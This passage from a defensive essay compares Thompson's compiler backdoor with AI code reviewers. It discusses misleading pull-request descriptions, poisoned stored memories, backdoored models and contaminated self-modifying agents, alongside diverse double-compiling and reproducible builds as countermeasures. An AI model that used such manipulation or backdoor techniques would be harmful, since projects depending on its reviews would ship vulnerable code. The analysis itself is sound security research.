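Finally, a manipulation usually ends with the session, because the software discards the prompt and the next review begins with the same weights as before. Schneier on Security points out the drawback: a model with no record of earlier attacks is equally vulnerable to the next one. A description that misleads the reviewer once may well do so again, but the attacker has to resubmit it each time, and each submission leaves something for an investigator to find.

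### What could make a manipulation last

A manipulation can outlast its session only if something carries it into later ones, such as stored memory, project rules or training.

Copilot's reviewer has a memory of this kind. According to GitHub (2026), it can store a fact about the project, with citations to the lines of code that support it. When Copilot starts another task on the project, the software adds the most recent facts to the prompt. The model is supposed to check the citations before it uses a fact. If the code contradicts the fact, the model should store a correction. If the fact is accurate and useful, the model should store it again with a new date.

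Suppose that Copilot reviews a change to the library's calendar module and stores a memory that the module rejects impossible dates. A programmer later removes that check. When Copilot reviews the fines code, it should look up the line cited in the memory, see that the check is gone and correct the memory. If it skips this step, it may approve fines code that relies on the missing check. Liu and Gao's results give some reason for concern, because the models they tested seemed to examine false assurances less carefully than false alarms.

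GitHub tested the system by planting false facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. Copilot noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory in every case. This is encouraging, but these facts were relatively easy to refute. The test is weaker evidence that Copilot would catch a false claim that the cited lines neither prove nor contradict, such as one about what the librarians want the code to do.

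GitHub's January announcement says that stored facts expire after 28 days, but its documentation adds that the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses a fact. A fact that Copilot uses every few weeks could therefore last indefinitely. Copilot can also store facts from pull requests closed without merging. If the library's maintainers reject a stranger's change, Copilot may still keep a fact from it, and the library then relies on the citation check to prevent harm.

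GitHub lets Copilot create a project-level memory only from the actions of a user who has permission to change the project and has turned the feature on. This keeps strangers from creating memories directly. It may not protect a project whose maintainer asks Copilot to review a stranger's pull request, because the request comes from someone with permission even though a stranger wrote the text under review.

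Copilot's memory resembles Thompson's compiler in that a session can receive a fact from an earlier session and store it again, passing it on. But Thompson's backdoor was dangerous because it persisted in a form that nobody read, whereas Copilot's facts are in plain language, and the project's owners can read and delete them. An organisation loses most of this advantage if nobody looks at the list of stored facts. Individual subscribers to Copilot's Pro plans have had the feature on by default since March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), so some may not know the list exists.

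The benefits of memory appear modest so far. In GitHub's tests, it raised the reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%. A project that receives many changes from strangers could reasonably do without it.

Copilot's coding agent and code reviewer share a memory. When Copilot both writes and reviews a change, an error in that memory that affected the code can also affect the review.

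Project rules last longer than memories because they have no expiry date. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, however, a harmful line in the instruction file stays visible. Removing it restores the reviewer's behaviour but does not undo the approvals the reviewer gave while the line was in place. The library would have to find the changes merged during that period and review them again.

In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan call this kind of persistence Thompson's attack "all over again". They point out that a summary of a manipulated conversation can carry the manipulation forward, while deleting the conversation also deletes useful context. The comparison is fair for systems that keep such records, but not for a reviewer that discards everything after each review. That reviewer can be misled repeatedly, but the manipulation doesn't carry over to the next review.

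Training is the most troubling of these routes because a trained model is as hard to read as Thompson's executable. If a company trains its next reviewer on code that the current one approved, each false approval becomes an example of acceptable code, and the new reviewer may learn to approve similar flaws. Ordinary review lacks this step, in which a reviewer's output helps to build its successor.

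The false approvals could still have an effect even among many correct ones. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) discusses how a small amount of tainted training data can matter even alongside far more clean data. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows that contamination can carry over into later versions of coding agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions, although success depended on factors outside the adversary's control.

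Go's developers reduced the equivalent risk by making their chain of compiler builds repeatable. Anyone can start with Go 1.4 and build each later version in turn, so the compiler never has to build itself, and Cox argues that a hidden backdoor therefore can't persist. A customer of a commercial AI reviewer can't repeat its training in the same way, because the customer has neither the training data nor the computing power.

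### How far to take the analogy

McDanel applies Thompson's attack fairly directly to AI that writes code. Attackers could publish altered versions of popular models on public download sites such as Hugging Face. An altered model might write flawed code only in particular circumstances, so ordinary tests would miss the flaws, and anyone who noticed one might dismiss it as a normal mistake. An organisation that downloaded such a model to review code would be in much the same position as Thompson's colleagues.

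Since McDanel doesn't expect inspection of the weights to work, he proposes comparing several models. Each model writes its own solution to the same task, and the other models measure how natural that solution looks to them. For a solution c with n tokens, model M gives the average

L(c, M) = (1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + … + log P(wₙ)]

where P(wₖ) is the probability that M assigns to the k-th token, given the tokens before it. McDanel averages L over the other models and reverses the sign, so a low score means that they find the code unsurprising. The system chooses the solution with the lowest score.

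McDanel explicitly assumes that the models have different enough origins that they don't all share the same hidden flaw, and that the malicious part makes up a fairly large share of the code. An invented example shows why the second assumption is hard to meet. Suppose ordinary tokens have a log probability of −0.5 and malicious ones −6. Four malicious tokens raise the score of a 20-token solution from 0.5 to 1.6, which is easy to notice. They raise the score of a 400-token solution only to 0.555, and two honest programmers' styles could easily differ by more than that. A serious vulnerability may take up a single line, so the method seems likely to miss many of the cases that matter. McDanel reports no experiments that would settle this.

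The proposal also doesn't transfer directly to code review. It compares several programs written for the same task, while a reviewer receives one program and returns a verdict. An organisation could compare the verdicts of different models instead, but how useful this is depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

Thompson's attack may deserve less attention than it gets. Cox writes that "no one needs Ken's backdoor" because there are much easier ways to attack software. Many projects run code from strangers, and hardly anyone checks that the executables they download match the published source. Likewise, someone who can get a false approval from an AI reviewer by trying different descriptions has little reason to corrupt the model's training.

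The harder attack could still be worthwhile for someone with more resources, because a corrupted model could affect every organisation that uses it, whereas a misleading pull request affects one project. Karger and Schell similarly judged in 1974 that a foreign agent could easily afford a trap door in a compiler.

In *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, Eline (2026) objects to the comparison on other grounds. Discussing models that write code, Eline argues that a compiler fit for serious use is also the product of a software community. Such a community maintains, among other things, a shared understanding of what programs in the language mean. If two compilers turn the same source into programs that behave differently, developers can often consult the language's definition to decide which compiler is wrong. There is no comparable definition of the correct verdict when two AI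 reviewers disagree about the library's fines code.

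## Diverse double-compiling and whether it carries over to AI reviewers

The rules of a programming language define what a program should do. Diverse double-compiling (DDC), the main defence against Thompson's attack, depends on this definition. An investigator rebuilds a suspect compiler by way of a different compiler and checks whether the result is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect. In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who described it in a few sentences and never pursued it. Wheeler named the technique, gave a proof of it and was the first to demonstrate it publicly.

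### Compiling twice

Let c(s, b) stand for the executable that compiler b produces from source code s. The suspect executable is A, and sA is the source code that supposedly matches it. A's developers say that they built it with another compiler, its parent, whose source code is sP. The investigator also needs a compiler from somewhere else, T, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler. DDC then takes two compilations and a comparison:

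Stage 1 = c(sP, T)

Stage 2 = c(sA, Stage 1)

Does Stage 2 = A?

In the first step, T compiles the parent's source code, which gives the investigator a fresh copy of the parent. In the second step, this fresh copy compiles the suspect's source code, as the original parent supposedly did. Many compilers compile themselves, in which case sP and sA are the same and the investigator compiles the same source code twice.

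A toy compiler shows why this works. Its source code contains the number 7 and a rule to write every number with two digits, so an uncorrupted executable contains 07. T writes numbers with four digits. Suppose someone has corrupted the suspect by adding an instruction, 99, which makes the compiler insert 99 again whenever it compiles its own source code.

| | Honest suspect | Corrupted suspect |
|---|---|---|
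| The suspect executable | 07 | 07 99 |
| The suspect compiles its own source | 07 | 07 99 |
| Stage 1: T compiles the source | 0007 | 0007 |
| Stage 2: Stage 1 compiles the source | 07 | 07 |
| Does Stage 2 match the suspect? | Yes | No |

Recompiling the source code with the suspect compiler won't reveal corruption, because a corrupted compiler reproduces itself as faithfully as a clean one does. Using T does reveal it, even though T's output, Stage 1, matches neither version. Stage 1 contains 0007 because T produced it, but it is also a working copy of the toy compiler, so it follows the two-digit rule when it produces Stage 2.

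Two different compilers normally produce different output, and T may even produce code for a different kind of processor. Wheeler complains of a persistent misconception that DDC expects their output to match. In a message about the Guix software distribution, zimoun gives an example with three C compilers. If clang and gcc each compile the source code of a third compiler, tcc, the two copies of tcc will probably contain different instructions, but they will do the same job. If each copy then compiles tcc's source code again, the two results should be identical.

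The same is true of any program. Two compilers would build different executables from the library's fines code, but both executables should charge 60p for a book that is three days late at 20p a day. In DDC, the program being compiled is itself a compiler, so its output is another executable instead of a sum of money.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler proved two main results. The first is that if Stage 2 is identical to A, then A does exactly what its source code specifies and nothing else. The argument has three steps:

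1. T translates sP correctly, so Stage 1 behaves as the parent's source code specifies.
2. That source code specifies a compiler that translates sA correctly, so Stage 2 does exactly what sA specifies.
3. A is identical to Stage 2, so A does exactly what sA specifies too.

The assumption about T allows it to have bugs, and even malicious code, as long as they don't affect the result of this one test. In the toy example, suppose T is also corrupt and plants a self-copying 88 in any compiler it builds. Stage 2 would then be 07 88, which matches neither version of the suspect, so the investigator would know something was wrong. The corrupted suspect would pass only if T planted the same 99.

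The second result is that an honest compiler will pass, so it is realistic to require a match. This result needs more assumptions. A must really have come from its stated parent and source code, and the parent must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. If the parent chose at random between equally good instructions, an honest compiler could fail the test. Wheeler suggests compiling a file twice with the same settings and comparing the results. If they differ, the investigator may be able to set a fixed seed for a random number generator or remove a timestamp. T doesn't have to be deterministic.

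The parent's source code also must not depend on anything the language leaves unspecified. Lisp, for example, has functions that return a set of items in no guaranteed order, so two correct Lisp systems could build slightly different versions of the same compiler. Wheeler describes how the developers of Steel Bank Common Lisp, a Lisp compiler, solved this by making the compiler sort the items first.

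Both results also assume that the investigator's computer is sound, that the program comparing the files gives correct results, and that the file under test is the one people run. Wheeler used software to find the proofs and a separate program to check every step, so a logical error is unlikely, and an attacker would have to make one of the assumptions false to defeat the test.

A match establishes that the executable and the source code correspond, but a mismatch shows only that at least one assumption is false. The cause could be an attack, a timestamp or a missing detail in the build instructions.

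### From a small C compiler to GCC

Wheeler demonstrated DDC on four compilers. The first was tcc, with the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler. The results did not match at first, and tracing the difference to two ordinary bugs in tcc took a lot of work. One made tcc use a longer form than necessary for some machine instructions. The other left two spare bytes of a 12-byte constant unset, so their contents depended on the surrounding system. Once Wheeler worked around both, the results were identical.

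The next two were small Lisp compilers, one clean and one that a researcher had corrupted as an experiment. Ordinary tests could not distinguish them. Both reproduced themselves and compiled a short factorial program to the same machine code. DDC gave a match for the clean compiler and a mismatch for the corrupted one. A list of the differences showed that the corrupted compiler contained a copy of a login program's source code, which a clean compiler does not need.

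The last was the C compiler in GCC, with Intel's C compiler as the trusted one. GCC stored the name of the build directory, so both builds had to use the same name. GCC's build process also reused an old copy of one library when it should have recompiled it, so the result contained code from two compilers. After Wheeler corrected this, the files matched.

Wheeler had first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora's developers had not recorded enough about how they built it, so he built a new copy for the experiment. The experiment shows that DDC works on a large industrial compiler, but it did not test the copy that Fedora's users were running.

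Wheeler also left GCC's supporting tools, such as the assembler and linker, out of the test. This leaves a gap, because *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) shows that a self-copying compromise can sit in a build tool that is not a compiler. DDC can cover such tools if the investigator treats them as part of the compiler, but the investigator then has more source code to compile and review.

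### Later use and the search for a different compiler

The first program that other people applied DDC to was GNU Mes, a small C compiler used as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source code. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) reports that developers from three Linux distributions each built Mes with a different major version of GCC, used the result to compile Mes again, and got identical files. They later got the same file starting from tcc instead of GCC.

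The three versions of GCC share a history, so a corruption that entered GCC early enough could be in all of them. Cascadian (2020), in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!*, quotes Wheeler's judgement that the compilers "aren't as diverse as one might like", agrees with it, and calls for more variety in both compilers and operating systems. The later test with tcc helps, although Wheeler notes that its details are sketchy.

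Several projects have since looked for more varied starting points. According to Wheeler, Yrjan Skrimstad at the University of Oslo planted Thompson's attack in the Go compiler in 2018 and detected it by running DDC with three other compilers. *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) presents pnut, a C compiler that can build itself and tcc from readable source files using only a shell, the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems. An investigator can repeat the build with different shells, including bash, ksh, dash and zsh. NLnet's *Pnut* describes a funded project to extend this route to GCC.

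Language models may also make it easier to get a second compiler. *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (Jones, 2026) mentions a C compiler written by a model that did very well on correct programs and very badly on incorrect ones. That would be a serious fault in everyday use, because programmers often make mistakes, but it matters much less in DDC, where T only has to compile one program that already works. The investigator would still have to build the new compiler without using the suspect one, which could otherwise corrupt it.

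DDC looks similar to N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the system accepts the majority's answer. Experiments have found that these versions fail together more often than expected by chance. Wheeler gives two reasons why this does not undermine DDC. First, N-version programs have to agree on every input they might receive, whereas DDC involves only one pair of source files. Second, DDC is meant to detect a corruption that copies itself into later compilers, which takes clever programming, so two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same one by accident. DDC would still miss an ordinary bug that both compilers shared and that affected both results in the same way, but its purpose is to find attacks.

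### Somebody still has to read the source

Passing DDC does not show that a compiler is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015, which in one update began inserting calls to a data-collection service into the programs it compiled. Microsoft had not documented this well, and it could have harmed users' privacy. DDC would not normally detect such behaviour, because if the compiler's source code includes the instructions to add the calls, an executable that adds them matches its source code.

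If a compiler passes DDC, programmers can read its source code instead of its executable. But they have to read the source of every version that took part, because an attacker could put a self-copying corruption into one version's source and remove it from the next, as Thompson did. Running DDC on each new version with an unrelated compiler would catch this, but checking one old version would not.

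Some critics think DDC concedes Thompson's point. paulj (2024), commenting on the Linux news site LWN about a project to build Linux from a minimal starting point, argues that such efforts prove Thompson right. paulj's reasons are that most people lack the skill or time for this work, and that it relies on very old software, which brings its own risks. Wheeler replies to this kind of objection that people can't avoid trusting others, any more than they can grow all their own food. He thinks the problem was the lack of a practical way to check whether that trust was justified. Most people will never run DDC, but they can compare their copy of a compiler with one that several independent groups have checked. They would still be trusting those groups, but an attacker would have to deceive all of them.

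Reviewing the source code is harder to hand over in this way. The compiler may be very large, so an organisation may well give the job to an AI reviewer. DDC would then show that the executable matches the source code, but the organisation's only evidence that the source code is harmless would be the reviewer's verdict. The models that Yang and colleagues tested missed between 22% and 68% of vulnerabilities that nobody had tried to hide. An attacker who can get a malicious change to the compiler's source code approved doesn't need Thompson's trick, and the resulting compiler would pass DDC because it matches its source code.

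### Retraining the reviewer by another route

DDC works for compilers because they meet three requirements: an honest rebuild gives the same result every time, the investigator can check whether two results are identical, and readable source code defines the right result. To apply DDC to an AI reviewer, an organisation could either try to rebuild the reviewer or have another model repeat the review.

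To rebuild the reviewer, an auditor would treat the model's weights as the executable and its training data and methods as the source code. If the vendor used an older model to write or grade some of the data, the auditor would first train a replacement for that model with different tools and use it to redo that work. The auditor would then train the reviewer again and compare the new weights with the vendor's.

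The first requirement is hard to meet because training usually involves random choices, and different chips round numbers slightly differently. With enough control over both, an auditor might be able to repeat the vendor's training exactly on the vendor's own equipment. But that would be like recompiling a suspect compiler with itself. If something in the vendor's tools had corrupted the original, it could corrupt the copy in the same way, and the two would match.

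DDC avoids this by reaching the same result by a different route, and training offers no obvious way to do that. In the toy example, T's four-digit numbers appeared in Stage 1 but not in Stage 2, because Stage 1 behaved exactly as the original parent should. Two models trained from the same recipe do not behave exactly alike. Even if both models were honest, the replacement would write somewhat different training examples from the older model's, and the reviewer would end up with different weights.

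Roesner and Kohno, for example, experimented with self-modifying coding agents. For one of the agents, they ran the process twice for 12 generations under each set of conditions, because each change builds on earlier ones and a second run gave different tools another chance to emerge. An investigator who compared the final agents from two such runs would expect them to differ even if nobody had interfered.

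In the same experiments, contaminated agents often stayed contaminated after further rounds of development on clean tasks, so an organisation can't assume that more training on clean material will make up for a contaminated starting point. This does not count against DDC, which would start again from an independent parent.

For the second requirement, a computer can easily check whether two files of weights are identical, but if two untampered training runs never match, every reviewer will fail the test, including the sound ones. The auditor could instead compare how the two models behave, but only on a sample of tests. If a hidden fault affected one review in a million, 10,000 test reviews would have only about a 1% chance of triggering it.

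Wheeler describes a similar obstacle to using DDC on computer chips. Checking that two chips are the same is much harder than checking that two files are. Researchers have shown that a saboteur at a chip factory could do harm by adding a single logic gate, the smallest working part of a chip. A test that allows for small differences between untampered chips could easily miss the added gate.

If the auditor did get identical weights, however, that would be strong evidence that the vendor had described the training honestly and that nobody had altered the weights afterwards. With a compiler, the auditor could then read the source code to find out what it does, but someone who read all of a model's training data would still not know how the model would respond to a particular pull request. The weights would also match if an attacker had tainted the published training data, because both copies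 of the model would have learned from it.

The original DDC can still help with the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that assembles the prompt, runs tools and posts comments. An organisation can check a compiler with DDC, then use that compiler to build the program from source code that people have reviewed. The agents in Roesner and Kohno's study are an intermediate case. Their underlying models stayed the same, and the contamination was in code and instructions that a person can read. Nobody can rebuild these agents exactly, but a defender can inspect what has changed.

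### Repeating the review with another model

Customers can't retrain a commercial model, but they can easily give the library's fines code to a second model and compare the two verdicts. This is what most organisations have in mind when they cross-check reviewers, but it resembles DDC less than retraining does.

DDC tests the compiler itself, whereas a second review tests a single verdict. Once an executable has passed DDC, people can use it to compile any number of programs. But if two models agree about the fines code, the library learns very little about whether the first model will be right about the next change.

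Comparing two reviewers' verdicts is also a much weaker test than comparing two executables. Executables thousands of bytes long will almost never be identical by coincidence, but verdicts often will be, because there are only two possible answers. If two reviewers each approved 90% of changes at random, without looking at the code, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The organisation could also compare their written comments, but even two uncompromised reviewers will rarely use the same words. Somebody would have to judge whether the comments describe the same problem, and if a third model does this, it could be subverted too.

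McDanel's proposal for AI-written code has no equality test to rely on, so it uses the other models to measure how natural each program is. The scores can rank several programs, but no score establishes a pass the way an identical executable does in DDC. The method therefore has no theorem like Wheeler's, and McDanel fairly describes it as a probabilistic approach.

Disagreement between reviewers is just as hard to interpret. After a DDC mismatch, the investigator knows that an assumption has failed and can look for the cause. But if one model approves the fines code and another rejects it, both may be working normally. They may differ in how seriously they rate a missing check, and even the same model sometimes gives a different verdict when asked again.

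Wheeler's two reasons for setting aside the N-version experiments don't apply to AI reviewers either. DDC involves one pair of source files, but a reviewer gets a new pull request each time. The corruption DDC looks for is very unlikely to arise twice by accident, whereas AI reviewers often miss ordinary vulnerabilities. Two models can easily give the same false approval without an attacker, so an organisation that relies on a second model has to find out how often the two models make the same mistakes.

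The most serious difference is that DDC makes the attacker do more work. To defeat it, someone who has corrupted one compiler must also plant a matching corruption in every other compiler the investigator might use, and each requires a separate break-in. With AI reviewers, the organisation itself sends the misleading pull request to the second reviewer. The same text may not mislead both models, but the attacker can try it on both without extra work.

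An organisation could reduce this exposure by giving the second model less to read. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that their reviewers detected the vulnerabilities again when not given the author's description. This resembles DDC in that the second tool works from the code without the author's account of it. But the author still writes the code, and a reviewer without the description may not know what the change is meant to do.

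### What the defender can keep

Wheeler points out that in DDC the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack has taken place. The attacker therefore has to prepare for every compiler the defender might pick, including one the defender writes privately. This timing is the most useful part of DDC for AI review.

An organisation can do something similar by waiting until the author has submitted the final version of a change and then picking a second model at random. If the organisation has five models to choose from and the change would mislead two of them, the change has a 40% chance of getting past the second review. The chance could be much higher if the attacker knew in advance which model the organisation would use and prepared for it.

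This works best if the attacker can't learn from the second reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues succeeded by adapting their attempts to the reviewers' responses. An organisation can keep the second model's name and comments private, so that outsiders have nothing to adapt to. The protection is only partial, because there are few highly capable models and anyone can practise on the public ones. The defender in DDC is better off, because a slow and limited compiler that nobody else has seen is enough, while a weak AI reviewer may miss the vulnerability.

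The defender can also wait for a model that did not exist at the time of the attack, since the attacker could not have practised on it before submitting the change. For compilers, Wheeler instead prefers an old one, because its developers could hardly have planted a corruption aimed at a compiler that nobody had written yet. An organisation that keeps its old pull requests can review the riskiest ones again whenever a better model comes out, though this may find a malicious change only after it has been running for months.

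The principle that the two tools should share as little history as possible also carries over. In diverse double-compiling, the suspect compiler ideally has never compiled any version of the trusted one. Similarly, a second AI reviewer that draws on the first one's stored memories could repeat its mistakes, even if the underlying models differ. The organisation should give the second reviewer its own memory or none, and use the version of the project's instruction file from before the change under review.

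Finally, the second tool doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. In DDC, T can be slow, buggy and even malicious, as long as this doesn't affect the one result that matters. Similarly, an unreliable second reviewer can still be useful when it reports a specific problem. If it reports that the new fines code charges borrowers twice for 29 February, a programmer can check by running the code with that date. But an approval gives the programmer nothing to run, so its value depends entirely on how often the second reviewer misses what the first one missed.

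## Reproducible builds and re-running a review

An organisation that doubts a verdict can have someone else repeat the original review and check whether the result is the same, instead of asking a different model. Software developers already do this with builds, in which tools turn source code into the files that people install. A reproducible build lets anyone with the same source and tools produce an identical file. Diverse double-compiling relies on this property, which is also useful for ordinary programs.

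### Building the same file twice

Debian, a version of Linux, publishes the source code of its packages, but most users install executables that somebody else has built. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, points out that nobody really knows whether the executables match the source. An attacker who broke into a build computer could add malicious code to an executable without changing the source.

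Suppose the library publishes its fines program and wants other libraries to be able to check the executable. It first specifies the exact version of every source file. It then records the build environment, including the build instructions and the versions of the compiler and all supporting packages. Debian keeps a similar record for each package it builds.

Next, the developers remove anything else that could affect the result. Timestamps are the most common problem, according to Levsen, followed by the name of the folder where the build ran. If a tool writes the current time into the executable, two builds a second apart will differ. The developers can make the tool use the date of the last change to the source instead. Two computers may also list the same files in different orders, so the build should sort the files before packing them together.

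Independent rebuilders then repeat the build and compare hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and with a modern method nobody knows how to make two different files that share a hash. If the library and three rebuilders all get the same hash, an attacker would have had to corrupt all four builds in the same way.

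In May 2026, rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release. Levsen's count covers the packages that Debian distributes, rebuilt in their recorded environments. The Reproducible Builds project also runs a harder test that varies the build conditions to find hidden causes of differences, and 95.4% of packages pass. Reaching these rates took more than a decade and fixes for over 4,000 bugs.

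Debian now enforces reproducibility to some extent. In May, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages can't enter the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce them, and neither can updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Levsen notes that the team can grant exceptions. According to the June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), 93% of the Nix package collection was reproducible in 2024, and two-thirds of IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, is reproducible now. The same report describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs a package only after independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it.

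### Starting from a smaller program

Rebuilders who all use the same corrupted compiler will produce the same corrupted file, and the hashes will match.

Bootstrappable builds reduce this risk by shrinking the program at the start of the chain. Developers begin with a program small enough for a person to check every byte. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeat the process with each new tool until they have a modern compiler. In 2023, Guix developers announced a chain that starts from a 357-byte program and passes through GNU Mes to GCC. As with diverse double-compiling, someone still has to trust the computer that runs the first steps and read the source code of every stage.

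### A faithful copy of a backdoor

Even a perfect toolchain does not help if the source is malicious. Levsen says that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly, and an attack in 2024 showed how this can happen.

The target was xz-utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor, which let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines through the standard remote login program. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

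The malicious code was already in the release archive that Linux distributions used as their source. The build ran correctly, and its instructions put the backdoor into the finished file. Anyone who rebuilt it from the same archive in the same environment would have got the same backdoored file, with a matching hash.

The archive differed from the project's public repository, which lacked one of the altered build files. A rebuilder who built the software from both might have noticed. But release archives often contained extra files that the developers' tools had generated, so a difference would not necessarily have looked suspicious. In a paper summarised by the Reproducible Builds project, Muto and Suzaki warn that rebuilders can reproduce a compromised build without detecting it. They propose keeping a tamper-evident record of the files that a build actually reads.

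An AI reviewer that had read only the public repository would not have seen the altered build file. An organisation can avoid this gap by recording a hash of the source the model read in the review record, and a hash of the source the compiler used in the build record. If the two differ, the approval doesn't apply to the program that people are running.

### A record that someone else can repeat

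To repeat a review, a second party needs to know everything that could have affected the verdict. The table lists what the library's record would need to contain.

| Part of the review | What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, version of the serving software, type of chip | A cheaper model could have produced the verdict |
| Instructions | The vendor's and the project's instructions in full | Someone could have relaxed them for one review |
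| Change | Hashes of the code before and after, the description and the discussion | The approval could belong to an earlier version |
| Retrieved material | Every file, issue and stored memory that the model read | The model could have relied on an outdated memory |
| Tool results | Each command, its output and the tool's version | Someone could have altered a test result |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and length limits | A repeat could differ by chance |
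| Result | Every comment and the verdict | Someone could have edited the verdict afterwards |

The closest published design is for assessing grant applications. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for public agencies that use a model to help with this work. The record contains the time, the model's output, hashes of the original application and the cleaned-up text that the model read, and hashes that identify the model and scoring rules. The agency can keep the scoring rules secret from applicants, and an auditor can still check that the agency used the approved version. A code-review vendor could keep its instructions secret in the same way, but anyone repeating the review would need to see them.

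A digital signature shows who made a record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the record was true, so someone has to repeat at least a sample of the reviews.

Small details can prevent a review from being repeated exactly, just as timestamps can prevent a build from being reproduced. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared a model's answers on different chips and found unexpected differences when a test ran past midnight. The model's standard template put the current date into the prompt, so requests that were meant to be identical differed. The date change affected up to 37.6% of the prompts in one comparison.

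Reviews that use tools are harder to repeat. If the model reads the same file as before, the second party can supply the recorded contents. But the repeated review may differ slightly and open a file whose contents were never recorded. The second party therefore needs a copy of the whole repository as it was at the time, and a way to run the same tools on it. It should rerun the tests even if the results were recorded, because a replay that reuses a forged test result will reproduce the verdict without revealing the forgery.

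The operator could also cheat without falsifying any records, by running the review ten times with different random seeds and keeping only the approval. To prevent this, the system can record each review in a log that nobody can edit before the review starts, and choose the seed by a rule that the operator doesn't control. The author shouldn't be able to predict the seed either, because an author with a copy of the model could then adjust the change until it was certain to pass. The system should therefore pick the seed only after the author has submitted the final version, as it should when choosing a second model at random.

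### Why identical requests get different answers

Most chat services choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. In principle, the same request then gives the same answer every time.

A language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it was sent one request 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about where the physicist Richard Feynman was born. From the next token, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

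Part of the cause is the way computers store numbers. A floating-point number keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small next to the huge number that rounding removes it. A language model performs a vast number of additions for each token, so doing them in a different order can slightly change the score it gives to each possible next word.

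The order changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up the additions differently for different sizes. A customer can therefore get a different answer because other people were using the service. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a chip finish their work, which many researchers had blamed, plays almost no part in ordinary use of a model.

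Batching may not explain everything, however. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that the default software on one type of Nvidia chip sometimes gave different answers even when it processed a request alone. In one case, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which reversed the order of two candidate tokens.

A single changed token can send the rest of the answer in another direction. If each token has probability p of changing, the chance that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is

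1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing between runs, a figure invented for illustration, a 500-token review would differ about 39% of the time. Most of these differences would affect only the wording. Qi and colleagues asked a model to choose function calls, which are structured requests to other software, and two of 188 calls changed when they varied the other requests in the batch. Farrag accidentally repeated some code reviews, and 2.6% of the verdicts changed.

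### Making the answers identical

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers to the Feynman request were then identical. In a separate speed test, the new routines increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

Other developers soon adopted the idea. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes one for vLLM, another widely used program, that runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. The feature is still in beta, but vLLM's developers have verified it on dozens of open models, including some from DeepSeek and OpenAI. jianyuh's *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) reports that DeepSeek built such routines for its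 V4 model.

Work in 2026 has made it possible to give one customer a repeatable review without slowing down every request on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a system that guarantees identical answers only for the requests that need them. Qi and colleagues do something similar by fixing the size and layout of the batch around a protected request. In their tests, the protected answers stayed identical however much the other requests varied. One version of the method took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in the same software. The guarantee applies only if the chip, software and batch size stay the same.

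A second party may well have different chips. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on three generations of Nvidia chips, using four sets of maths and science questions. Without correction, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the questions in a set. With routines that fix the order of the main calculations, the text was identical across the chips for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the other combination, the text differed for one question, but the final answer was the same. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models, or for chips from different manufacturers.

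An organisation can therefore realistically repeat a review exactly with an open model. With a closed model, only the vendor can do this, and *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that an identical repeat doesn't establish which model ran. A vendor that had secretly used a cheaper model could use it again and get the same answer.

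### Checking which model ran

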